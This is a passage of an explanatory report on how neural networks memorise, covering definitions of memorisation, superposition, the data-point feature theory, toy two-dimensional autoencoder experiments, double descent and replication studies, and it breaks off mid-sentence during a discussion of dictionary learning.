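# Data-Point Features and Generalising Features: Theories of How Neural Networks Memorise

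## Memorisation, features and superposition

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of training examples. A right answer might be the label of a photograph or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The purpose is to get good answers on new examples, but training only lowers the error on the training examples, and there is more than one way to do that. A network can generalise, which means using structure that many examples share, such as the shape of a cat's ear. It can also memorise, which means storing something that helps with only one example.

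Neural networks both memorise and generalise, but it is much less clear how they represent what they memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), working at the AI company Anthropic, proposed an answer in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. In their theory, which they called naive, a memorising network represents single training examples the way it would otherwise represent general properties of its input, and packs many of them into the same few dimensions. The theory rests on two ideas, memorisation and superposition.

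### Four meanings of memorisation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of memorisation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, surveyed the existing definitions and found them inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Four of these definitions recur in the research on this theory.

The simplest measure of memorisation is the gap between training error and test error (the error on examples kept out of training). If a classifier labels every training photograph correctly but only 86 per cent of new ones, the gap is 14 percentage points. The gap is a single figure for the whole network, so researchers cannot tell from it which photographs the network memorised.

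A second definition comes from an experiment on ordinary image classifiers that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) report in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 one of its ten classes at random, so that nothing about a picture helped to predict its label. The networks still fitted the labels, with no change to the training settings. A small version of the Inception design reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on the test set, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels it reached 100 and 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Training took only slightly longer than on true labels. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted the labels when the images were pure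 noise.

The standard explanation of generalisation at the time was that a network's design, or a penalty applied during training, limits the functions it can represent. A network that can fit any labels is not limited in that sense, yet it generalises well when the labels are true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still draws this lesson from the experiment. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, finds the result less mysterious. Wilson fitted a polynomial with powers up to 150, penalising the higher powers more heavily. It gave reasonable curves for structured data and also passed through every point of pure noise, so a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions can do both. This seems to explain why the two abilities coexist, but it leaves open how a network fits noise internally. Defining memorisation as fitting random labels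 has the advantage of certainty, since there is nothing to learn except the individual answers, but it is artificial because few real datasets are like that.

Counterfactual memorisation works on single examples and ordinary data. It is the expected loss (the training error) on an example when the example is absent from training, minus the expected loss when it is present:

mem(x) = E[loss on x, trained without x] − E[loss on x, trained with x]

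The idea of counterfactual memorisation comes from work on classifiers by Vitaly Feldman, who used it to argue that a good learner has to memorise rare cases. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied it to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replacing the loss with the share of tokens predicted correctly and reversing the sign to match. Retraining a model for every document would be impractical, so they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. An old press release set entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that including it in the training set raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points.

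The last definition concerns what a language model can output. In the version used in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a passage is extractable if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. This is easy to test and matters for privacy and copyright, but an exact match may only mean that the text was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage from its training set, the model produced the next ten exactly in 7.54 per cent of cases. For passages from entries written after training ended, the rate was about 1.84 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having seen it. When the model had to produce 50 tokens instead of ten, these false matches almost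 disappeared.

Text can also be memorised without being extractable. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, on *The Da Vinci Code* and a later book by the same author that the model could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than any passage in the later book, but passages covering only 12.3 per cent were likely enough to be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests.

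One example shows how far the four definitions can diverge. The news articles that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues studied include many near-identical notices telling a company's investors that new options have begun trading. Suppose a model is given the opening of the notice about Digital Realty Trust and continues it word for word, including the $1.00 bid.

- The notice is extractable, so by that definition the model has memorised it.
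- Its counterfactual score is 0.036, which is close to nothing. Models that never saw this notice had seen its siblings.
- It adds little to the gap between training and test error, because a model would do about as well on the same template in unseen articles.
- In the random-label sense, most of the notice has a pattern to learn. The price does not, as far as the preceding words show, and a model that reliably gets it right has probably stored it.

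The pattern extends beyond financial notices. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between counterfactual memorisation and the number of copies. By contrast, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that extraction rises with repetition. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, got both results from one set of training runs. They trained a language model on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the most common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. By the counterfactual measure, the order was reversed.

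The theory of Henighan and colleagues is closest to the counterfactual definition, since it concerns features that a network stores for a single example and that would be useless without it. A passage with thousands of copies is a harder case because it is a recurring property of the data, much like a common phrase.

### Features, interference and superposition

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. A list of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the direct forerunner of the 2023 theory, starts from the observation that properties of the input often correspond to directions in this space. In some models that represent words as points, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen",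 as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction.

The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A floppy ear plausibly qualifies. "Being training image number 4,071" fits less naturally, because it depends on which images happened to be in the training set, but the 2023 theory needs to count it as a feature. The rest of this report therefore distinguishes two kinds of feature. A generalising feature occurs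 in many examples and is useful on unseen ones, while a data-point feature responds to one training example and is useful only for that example.

An m-dimensional space has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features as directions in that space, some directions must overlap, so a feature that is present partly registers as another that is absent, an error called interference. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, despite the interference.

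Superposition helps when features have high sparsity (S), the probability that a given feature is absent from an example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features sharing one dimension. One feature pushes the activation to +1 and the other to −1, so a positive activation is read as the first feature, a negative one as the second, and zero as neither. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, the total expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller.

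The decoder has to be nonlinear for this to work. The usual nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, a list of feature values x is squeezed into fewer dimensions and then rebuilt:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and b is a bias, a constant added to each output. Such networks were trained on five features of unequal importance with only two hidden dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent sparsity it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

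In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length one and a single feature is present at full strength, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two opposite features read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the false positives but also makes the true reading too low, which longer directions can partly correct. The arrangement is therefore manageable for one feature at a time, but it fails when two features that are not neighbours are present. Each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.31 from both and reads 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero output.

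How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. With five independent features at 90 per cent sparsity, about 8 per cent of inputs contain two or more. At 99 per cent sparsity, the figure is about 0.1 per cent.

### Double descent and weight decay

Weight decay is a penalty, in its basic form proportional to the sum of the squared weights, that pulls weights towards zero and so discourages solutions that need large ones. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, then rises, then falls again as a model grows. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in a variety of modern networks, and also when they varied the length of training instead of the model's size. The error peaks where the model can only just fit its training set. That point depends on the amount of data, so adding data to a model of fixed size can push it into the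 peak and make it worse, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows for one of the simplest models in statistics. The effect is easy to suppress. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes it as appearing without early stopping or penalties such as weight decay, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

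### The cost of a lookup table

The obvious way for a language model to recite texts is with a lookup table, in which each neuron detects one passage and makes the network produce the right continuation. Something close to this works in theory. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can fit any answers to n examples using n hidden neurons. Their construction lines the examples up along a single direction and gives each one a neuron that switches on just before it. It then sets the output weights in order, so that each neuron corrects the error left by the earlier ones.

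This scheme needs a separate neuron for each passage, so a million passages need a million neurons. If the passages appear equally often, each neuron is active only once in a million passages, and none of them helps with grammar, arithmetic or passages outside the table. Henighan and colleagues call the scheme extremely inefficient but a perfect candidate for superposition.

The reason is that data-point features are as sparse as features can be. In a training set of T different examples, each is present in exactly one, so its sparsity is 1 − 1/T, the highest possible for a feature that occurs in the set at all. Ordinary sparse features seldom coincide, but two data-point features never do, because the network processes one example at a time. The failure in the pentagon, where two features together produce a third, therefore cannot happen on the training set. The only remaining problem is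 the weak reading on neighbouring directions, which a bias can remove. The bias also causes fading, but this does little harm here because a data-point feature only has to be on or off.

The directions can therefore be much closer together. With ten evenly spaced in a plane, the readout is 1 for the true feature and 0.81 for a neighbour, so a threshold of 0.9 separates the two. With a hundred, the neighbour's readout is 0.998. The network can still separate them, but it needs very precise weights or very large ones, and weight decay discourages large weights. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more directions.

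This saves neurons, but the weights still have to store the wording of each passage. "Never at once" is strictly true only of whole examples, since one text may quote another. The argument also doesn't show that training would find such an arrangement. Henighan and colleagues looked for it in a network with two hidden dimensions, which can be plotted directly. On small training sets, they found the examples spaced out as the corners of a regular polygon.

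## The data-point feature theory and the toy network behind it

Henighan and colleagues drew a general theory from these polygons. They proposed that a network memorises and overfits when it operates on data-point features, and generalises when it operates on generalising features. It packs both kinds into superposition in the same way, and which kind it packs depends on how much training data it has. They expected the theory to be "overly simplistic" but hoped it pointed towards some useful principles.

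Researchers who study how networks compute their answers had mostly succeeded with the parts that follow general rules. In the LessWrong thread *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one of the paper's authors described a worry that memorisation might be too messy for anyone to untangle. The author found the toy results encouraging because an overfitted network that looked very messy from one angle turned out to be simple from another.

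### A network with two hidden numbers

The network, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), is the one that Elhage and colleagues had used. Each input x is a list of n = 10,000 numbers, which stand for the features of imaginary data. Each entry is zero with probability S = 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an example has ten nonzero entries on average. The network has to rebuild all 10,000 entries from only m = 2 hidden numbers. The error is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, averaged over the examples, with every entry weighted equally.

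Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so there was no fixed set to memorise. Henighan and colleagues trained on a fixed set of T examples and varied T. They also scaled each example to length one, so the squares of its entries add up to one. This scaling makes memorising easier for a network that uses the same matrix W to compress and to rebuild. It also gives the error a convenient scale, since a network that outputs only zeros has an error of 1.

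The data are so sparse that two random examples have on average 0.01 active entries in common, which means about one pair in a hundred overlaps. Five examples make ten pairs, and the chance that none of them overlaps is about 90 per cent. Thirty examples make 435 pairs, of which about four overlap. The vectors in a small training set are therefore almost orthogonal (at right angles to one another), which makes the examples easiest to store separately. Henighan and colleagues chose this sparsity to get the most extreme version of the effect.

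Henighan and colleagues trained each network for 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set instead of a small batch. They used the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size for every weight separately, with a weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then fell gradually to zero. The number of updates, the full batches and the falling learning rate all seemed to matter. Even so, training with two hidden dimensions sometimes got stuck, and in some experiments they trained several networks from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training error.

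Chris Olah, a co-author, had predicted the behaviour in roughly this set-up before anyone had run it, which counts in the theory's favour. But Tom Henighan had to tune the settings carefully to bring it out. With only two dimensions, training apparently doesn't reach the neat solution by default. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions were much less sensitive to the settings.

### From a polygon of examples to a pentagon of features

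One can look inside such a network by plotting either the columns of W, which are the directions of the 10,000 input features, or the hidden vectors h = Wx of the training examples. On small training sets, the columns form a confusing scatter, while the hidden vectors form the regular polygon, with one corner for each example.

When the training set has about 5,000 examples or more, about five of the 10,000 features have long columns in W. These columns form a pentagon, and the network barely represents the other features. The examples' hidden vectors form the same pentagon, because hardly any example contains more than one of the five features. Most contain none, since only about 25 of 5,000 examples would contain at least one of a given five features.

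Between these extremes, from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, Henighan and colleagues found neither structure and described the networks as messier and harder to interpret.

To follow the change in numbers, they defined the dimensionality of a training example, which is roughly the share of a dimension that the example has to itself:

D = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here h_i is the hidden vector of example i, and ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length one. The numerator is the squared length of h_i. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every example's hidden vector, including h_i, onto ĥ_i. An example whose hidden vector is at right angles to all the others has D = 1. If two examples have the same hidden vector and all the others are at right angles to it, each of the two has D = 1/2.

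The value for a regular polygon follows from a little trigonometry. All the hidden vectors have the same length r, so the numerator is r². An example k places further round the circle is at an angle of 2πk/T and contributes r²cos²(2πk/T) to the denominator. Since cos²a = ½ + ½cos 2a, and the cosines of evenly spaced angles cancel when T is at least 3, the T contributions add up to r²T/2. Dividing gives

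D = r² / (r²T/2) = 2/T

The T training examples share the two hidden dimensions equally, so each gets 2/T of a dimension. With m hidden dimensions, each gets m/T, and the measured dimensionalities were close to this value on small training sets.

The same formula applies to features if the columns of W replace the hidden vectors. A perfect pentagon would give each of the five features a dimensionality of 2/5. The measured values were noticeably lower, probably because the other 9,995 features each add a little to the denominator.

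Narrow networks generally represent only a fraction of their features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network, also with 10,000 equally important features, and varied its width m. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with columns of substantial and nearly equal length and the other with columns of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. The network represented every feature only above a critical width, which grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For ten active features out of 10,000, this gives a width of about 70, up to a constant factor. The formula is meant for much larger numbers, so this is only a rough guide, but two dimensions are clearly far too few.

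### How two dimensions can store any number of examples

Henighan and colleagues note that, given unlimited numerical precision, this network can use two dimensions to memorise any number of orthogonal unit-length examples. The algebra that shows how it does this also shows what the storage requires.

Suppose the T training examples are orthogonal. Their entries are nonnegative, so each input is active in at most one example. Let X_i be the strength of input i in its example. We choose a hidden vector h for each example and set the column of W for input i to X_i times the hidden vector of its example. W then maps each example to its own hidden vector, because the squares of the example's entries sum to one.

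To rebuild the input, the network measures how far the current hidden vector extends along each column. Let the hidden vectors form a polygon of radius r. If input i belongs to the example that is present, its reading is X_i·r². If a different example is present, at an angle θ, its reading is X_i·r²·cos θ. The bias b_i and the ReLU have to turn the first reading into X_i and the second into zero:

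X_i·r² + b_i = X_i, so b_i = −X_i(r² − 1)

X_i·r²·cos θ + b_i ≤ 0

The hardest case is a neighbour on the polygon, where θ = 2π/T. Putting the bias into the inequality and dividing by X_i gives

r² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

With vectors at least this long, the network reproduces every training example perfectly. For five examples and an input of strength 0.4, the smallest possible r² is 1.45 and the bias is −0.18. The input's own example gives a reading of 0.58, which the bias reduces to an output of 0.40. A neighbour gives a reading of 0.18, which the bias reduces to zero. The remaining examples give negative readings, which the ReLU would set to zero even without the bias.

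| Training examples (T) | Angle between neighbours | Required squared length (r²) | Required length (r) | Bias on an input of strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 36° | 5.2 | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| 30 | 12° | 46 | 6.8 | −18 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | 22.5 | −202 |

When r² takes the smallest value the condition allows, neighbouring corners of the polygon are exactly √2 apart, the same distance as between two orthogonal unit-length examples in the original 10,000 dimensions. To fit more examples at this spacing, the circle has to grow, so the required length rises in proportion to T.

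The two hidden numbers carry very little information in this scheme, because they only identify the example, while the matrix W and the biases hold its contents. The algebra also explains why the columns of W looked confusing to anyone who expected each one to be a meaningful feature. Inputs that occur in only one example, the same one, have columns that point in the same direction, with lengths that depend on each input's strength in that example. An input that occurs in two examples has a column that mixes two directions.

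Generalising features cannot use a large negative bias so freely, because they vary in strength. A feature of strength x gives a reading of r²x, and r²x + b equals x for every strength only if r² = 1 and b = 0. Without a bias to cancel interference, neighbouring features must be at least 90 degrees apart to avoid it, so only four fit in two dimensions. The pentagon fits a fifth but introduces some error. A memorised example always has the same strength, so a large negative bias does not prevent an accurate reading.

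### Measured lengths stop growing at about 30 examples

If the hidden vectors formed a perfect polygon, they would keep getting longer as the training set grew. Henighan and colleagues found that their length increased only up to about T = 30. It then fell, most steeply in the disordered middle range, and levelled off on large training sets.

Below the peak, one detail of the algebra matches the trained networks well. In the construction, the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is r√T and that of the biases is (r² − 1)√T, so the biases should be smaller than the weights up to six examples and larger from seven onwards. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, reports that the biases do go from smaller to larger than the weights, but he doesn't say exactly where.

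Above the peak, the networks cannot be storing their examples perfectly, because storing 100 examples perfectly would take vectors more than three times as long as storing 30, and the measured vectors are shorter. The examples' dimensionality still stays close to 2/T until the middle range begins. So over most of the small-data range, the network keeps the polygon but must reproduce its examples imperfectly, with faded outputs, traces of neighbouring examples, or both.

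Weight decay could stop the growth, since the sum of the squared weights in the perfect solution is r²T, which is about 7 for five examples, 1,400 for 30 and 51,000 for a hundred. Limited precision could also stop it. With a hundred examples, an input of strength 0.4 has a reading of 202.7 when its own example is present and 202.3 when a neighbour is, and a 0.1% error in the hidden lengths is enough to obscure the difference.

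The training schedule may have been the tightest limit. AdamW changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each update, so a parameter can move by at most about 25 over the whole schedule. With ten active inputs, each typically has a strength of about 0.32, and perfect storage then needs biases of about −14 for 30 examples, −25 for 40 and −160 for 100. On this rough estimate, the schedule was too short to store more than about 40 examples perfectly, which is close to the observed peak. The estimate does not explain why the lengths then fell instead of staying level.

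With more hidden dimensions, the vectors could be much shorter. The condition r² ≥ 1/(1 − cos θ) holds for any arrangement of equally long vectors, where θ is the smallest angle between two of them, and the same number of vectors can be spread further apart on a sphere than on a circle. In two dimensions, which are convenient for drawing, the required r² grows with the square of T. In three it grows in proportion to T, and in five only with its square root.

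### The bump in test error

Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random examples at each dataset size and averaged their errors on new examples. This average test error had a clear bump between the polygon range and the pentagon range, so adding data made the network worse before making it better. They identified this as double descent.

The scale of the error helps to interpret the bump. Suppose a network has memorised 30 examples by the construction above and is given a new one. The new example shares at most one or two active inputs with the training set, so its hidden vector is short and the large negative biases suppress every output. The network outputs zeros, and its error is 1. An error above 1 therefore means that the network's outputs are worse than zeros, because it responds to new examples with fragments of something else.

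By Jermyn's reading, the published error peaked at only about 1.01, while Jermyn's own networks reached 5,000 with what should have been the same settings. Neither Jermyn nor the original authors could explain the difference. Both found the bump in the same general place, so it seems to be real, but its height is uncertain.

With two hidden dimensions, the improvement on the far side is also tiny. Each of the 10,000 features accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total error, so representing five of them perfectly would lower it by 0.0005. When a commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that the pentagon should be called the more general solution, one of the authors correctly answered that it was the only version to do better than random.

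The bump also appears with more than two hidden dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied T and m together, again with four networks for each combination, and found regions where adding data raised the test error and regions where adding hidden dimensions raised it. With m = 4, where training is more reliable, lower weight decay and longer training each made the bump larger, and raising the weight decay to 1.0 removed it. Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, found the bump with a tenth as many features and in two other simple designs.

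The theory accounts for these effects because storing many examples requires large weights, which take time to build up and which weight decay discourages. But Nakkiran and colleagues had already found similar effects in much larger networks that nobody had examined for data-point features, so the bump and its response to weight decay may have a more general cause.

### The same bump in linear regression

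Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, found a bump in test error with ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. This model has no hidden layer and nothing to put into superposition. They fitted it to one synthetic dataset and three real ones, on Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. In all four, the test error rose sharply where the number of training examples equalled the number of weights, the point at which the model can only just fit its training data.

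A smaller version shows why. In it, the true rule is y = a + c, and the model learns one weight for each of the two inputs, a and c.

The first training example is a = 1, c = 0, with the correct answer 1. It contains no information about the weight on c. The model uses the smallest weights that fit, which are 1 for a and 0 for c. For the test input a = 0, c = 1, it predicts 0 when the correct answer is 1, an error of 1.

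The second example is a = 1, c = 0.01, and its recorded answer is 1.11 instead of the correct 1.01. To fit both examples, the model has to produce the extra 0.11 from an input of only 0.01, so it gives c a weight of 11, and the test error is now 10.

The third example is a = 0, c = 1, with the correct answer 1. It isolates the effect of c, and the best compromise among the three examples gives c a weight of about 1.0005. The test error falls to 0.0005.

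The second example did the damage because it varied c only slightly and had an error in its answer. Schaeffer and colleagues express this in a formula for the part of the prediction error that explodes:

Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x_test · v_r)(u_r · E)

The sum runs over independent directions v_r in the space of inputs. The singular value σ_r measures how much the training inputs vary along direction r, and dividing by a small σ_r makes the term large. The factor x_test · v_r is how far the test input extends in that direction. E is the list of residual errors, the part of each training answer that even the best model of this type would get wrong, and u_r · E is how much of E lines up with direction r. The error becomes very large only if 1/σ_r, x_test · v_r and u_r · E are all large for the same direction. Very small singular values are most likely when the number of examples is close to the number of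 weights, because a new example then adds little in any direction that the earlier ones have not already covered.

To check the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues discarded the small singular values, confined the test inputs to directions in which the training data varied a lot, and replaced the answers with ones that a linear model could fit exactly. Each change on its own reduced or removed the spike.

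Henighan and colleagues saw double descent in the toy experiment even though it had no label noise, since the network's target is its own input. They suggested that the lossy compression took the place of noise, and the formula supports this. Residual errors need not be random, and even the best network leaves a large residual because two numbers cannot hold 10,000 features.

The bump is therefore weak evidence for data-point features, because a model without any hidden features can have one too. But the regression explanation may not fully apply to the toy network, which is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Linear autoencoders behave differently from linear regression. Lupidi, Gideoni and Jayalath (2023), in *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?*, trained a linear autoencoder on datasets of 8 to 1.1 million examples and saw no bump. They saw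 none in a nonlinear autoencoder either, and suspected that double descent might not occur in this kind of task.

Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, showed that the general suspicion was wrong and explained part of the result. They proved that a linear autoencoder's test error never rises as its narrowest layer widens, provided the training data vary in every input direction. In their experiments, nonlinear autoencoders showed double descent, mostly when much of the training data was very noisy. It did not appear when a fifth of the examples or fewer contained noise.

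So the nonlinearity seems to be essential for autoencoders, unlike for regression. Polygons with more than three corners also need it, because without a ReLU to remove interference from neighbouring corners, a network with two hidden dimensions can reproduce at most three orthogonal examples exactly. This is consistent with the idea that the toy network's bump comes from stored examples that no longer fit, although Rahimi and colleagues did not look for data-point features and their noisy data are very different.

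Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the theory's central distinction. A linear model with more weights than examples can predict by comparing the new input with every training example, using a table of similarities between examples called the Gram matrix. With more examples than weights, the solution uses a table of how the input features vary together. They likened data-point features to the Gram matrix and generalising features to the second table. The two tables have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which describe how much the data vary in each independent direction, and predictions based on similarity to stored examples are often good. In their workshop paper, they concluded that Henighan and colleagues' terminology could be more precise. *Double Descent Demystified*, a longer version published in ICLR Blogposts, calls the dichotomy incorrect.

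A model can work from its training examples and still generalise. One that predicts house prices from similar houses, for example, is useful for houses it has never seen. The toy network cannot generalise this way, because a new example has almost nothing in common with any stored one and the biases suppress any small overlap. A data-point feature in the strict sense is useful only for its own example, so it differs from an entry in the Gram matrix, which records how similar two examples are. The house-price example does, however, count against the broader claim that a network organised around its training examples must be overfitting.

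### From the toy to real networks

The polygons are much better evidence than the bump. They show the hidden vectors directly, and the spacing of those vectors matches an exact account of how the network could rebuild each example. Henighan and colleagues established that ordinary training can produce data-point features in superposition, at least in a network built to favour them. They did not establish how often this happens in other networks, and small changes to a toy network can have large effects.

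Shi and colleagues point out that the arrangements of features Elhage and colleagues mapped in the earlier toy experiments are the ones training happened to reach, and that they depend on the distribution of the features, the nonlinearity and the error measure. Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative models of superposition*, changed only a few of these choices. Their network had 100 inputs, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU, and its error counted only one target input in each example, so false readings on the other inputs did not add to the error. The network gave each of the 100 inputs a direction, and in the run they show, it gave the highest output to the right input for 31 of them. Critics replied that ignoring false readings makes the task unrealistically easy. Roe and Goldstein, who had spent about 30 hours on the work, largely accepted this, but their result supports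 their warning against assuming that results from toy models hold generally.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that when there are fewer examples than input features, T data-point features explain the training set just as well as 10,000 generalising ones, and with far fewer parts. The experimenters know that the 10,000 inputs are the real features because they made the data, but 30 nearly orthogonal examples provide no evidence of this. On this view, the network's description of the training data is reasonable, although it is useless on new data. The author who replied agreed that the argument had some merit and that its importance depends on what natural data are like.

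The author guessed that natural data resemble the toy data in important ways. A language model probably has features for particular people, restaurants and street corners, many of which may appear less than once in ten million words or word pieces. A passage that recurs many times in a large corpus may also act like an example in a small training set. But real examples overlap far more than the toy ones. Two photographs of cats share fur, ears and whiskers, and two news articles share most of their vocabulary and grammar. If a network memorises one of them, its hidden vector will probably combine many generalising features with, at most, a small part specific to that example, and the memorisation will not be visible as a regular polygon.

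## What makes the toy network switch from examples to features

The polygons and pentagons come from networks that one team tuned with great care, so replication matters. Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn both reproduced them, and Henighan and colleagues published Jermyn's and Hobbhahn's comments alongside the paper. Jermyn also investigated what determines when the network switches from examples to features.

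### Two replications

Jermyn followed the published description as closely as possible, with two hidden dimensions, and found the same three ranges but with different boundaries.

| | Original networks | Jermyn's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder begins at about | 700 examples | 100 examples |
| Pentagon of features begins at about | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest average test error | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

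The disordered range therefore covers a factor of seven in the original networks and a factor of 200 in Jermyn's. Since every example has length one, an error of 5,000 means the outputs were roughly 70 times as long as the examples the network should have returned. The biases in Jermyn's networks were also about three times larger at their peak than the original ones. These differences remained when Jermyn ran the networks several times. Henighan and colleagues suspected some difference in the training settings, but it did not worry them much because they cared more about whether the transition exists than where it falls. That is reasonable for their main claim, but the unexplained factor of four is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what sets the position of the switch.

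Hobbhahn changed the set-up more, using 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and a sparsity of 0.99 instead of 0.999, so an example still had ten active inputs on average. The same shapes appeared on training sets a tenth of the size.

The transition also occurred in a network Hobbhahn built with separate matrices for compressing and rebuilding the input and a ReLU on the hidden layer. This ReLU sets negative hidden values to zero, so the points cannot form a circle around the origin. Instead, the biases shift the circle to where both hidden values are positive. Near the transition, the points form a horseshoe.

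In another variant, the network had to identify the largest entry in the input instead of rebuilding it. Hobbhahn trained it with cross-entropy loss, the usual error measure for classifiers, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. One such network, trained on 500 examples, was right on every training example and no test example. With larger training sets, test accuracy rose above chance, after the same kind of bump in test error.

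### Failing storage or recurring features

When Jermyn asked what sets the scale of the switch, the original authors proposed two hypotheses.

One explanation is that the network stores examples until they no longer fit, then switches to features. Since weight decay limits the large weights that storage requires, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen at a smaller training-set size. Jermyn trained networks with different amounts of weight decay and plotted the largest dimensionality of any feature, which jumps when the pentagon forms. The jump happened at the same training-set size regardless of the amount of weight decay.

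This counts against only one version of the hypothesis, since numerical precision and the length of training also limit storage and Jermyn did not test those. But the timing fits poorly with every version. Judging by the lengths of the hidden vectors, perfect storage breaks down at around 30 or 40 examples, while the features appear only after thousands. The result also rules out weaker weight decay in Jermyn's runs as the full explanation for the mismatch between the two sets of networks. Weaker decay could have produced the larger biases and the higher bump, but it would not have moved the start of the pentagon from 5,000 to 20,000.

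The other hypothesis is that a feature can be distinguished from the examples that contain it only after it has occurred several times, alongside different features. Suppose inputs 12 and 407 each occur once, in the same example. One direction for the pair then works as well as two separate directions. If input 12 later occurs with input 8, and again with input 951, it starts to be useful to give input 12 its own direction. A feature occurs T(1 − S) times on average, so on this hypothesis the switch should come at the same value of T(1 − S) whatever the sparsity.

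Jermyn trained networks at several sparsities and plotted the feature dimensionalities against T(1 − S), the average number of times each feature appears in the training set. The jumps in dimensionality lined up at roughly 10 appearances per feature. This figure is best taken as an order of magnitude, since with S = 0.999 the original networks switched at about 5 appearances and Jermyn's replication at about 20.

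Hobbhahn's tenfold shift fits too, because features that are ten times as frequent need a tenth as many examples to recur equally often. But it would also fit a rule that puts the switch at a fixed multiple of n, because Hobbhahn also cut n tenfold. Jermyn's comparison of sparsities distinguishes the two rules only if n stayed the same.

There is some theory behind the recurrence hypothesis. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied a problem in which each observation is a sum of a few unknown directions, and the task is to work out the directions from the observations alone. A direction that never occurs is beyond recovery, because, as *Dictionary Learning with Few Samples and Matrix Concentration* (2015) points out, changing it would leave the data exactly as they were. So the least one needs is for every feature to appear once. This is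 the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random cards until the set is complete, and the answer is about

(1/θ) · ln n examples,

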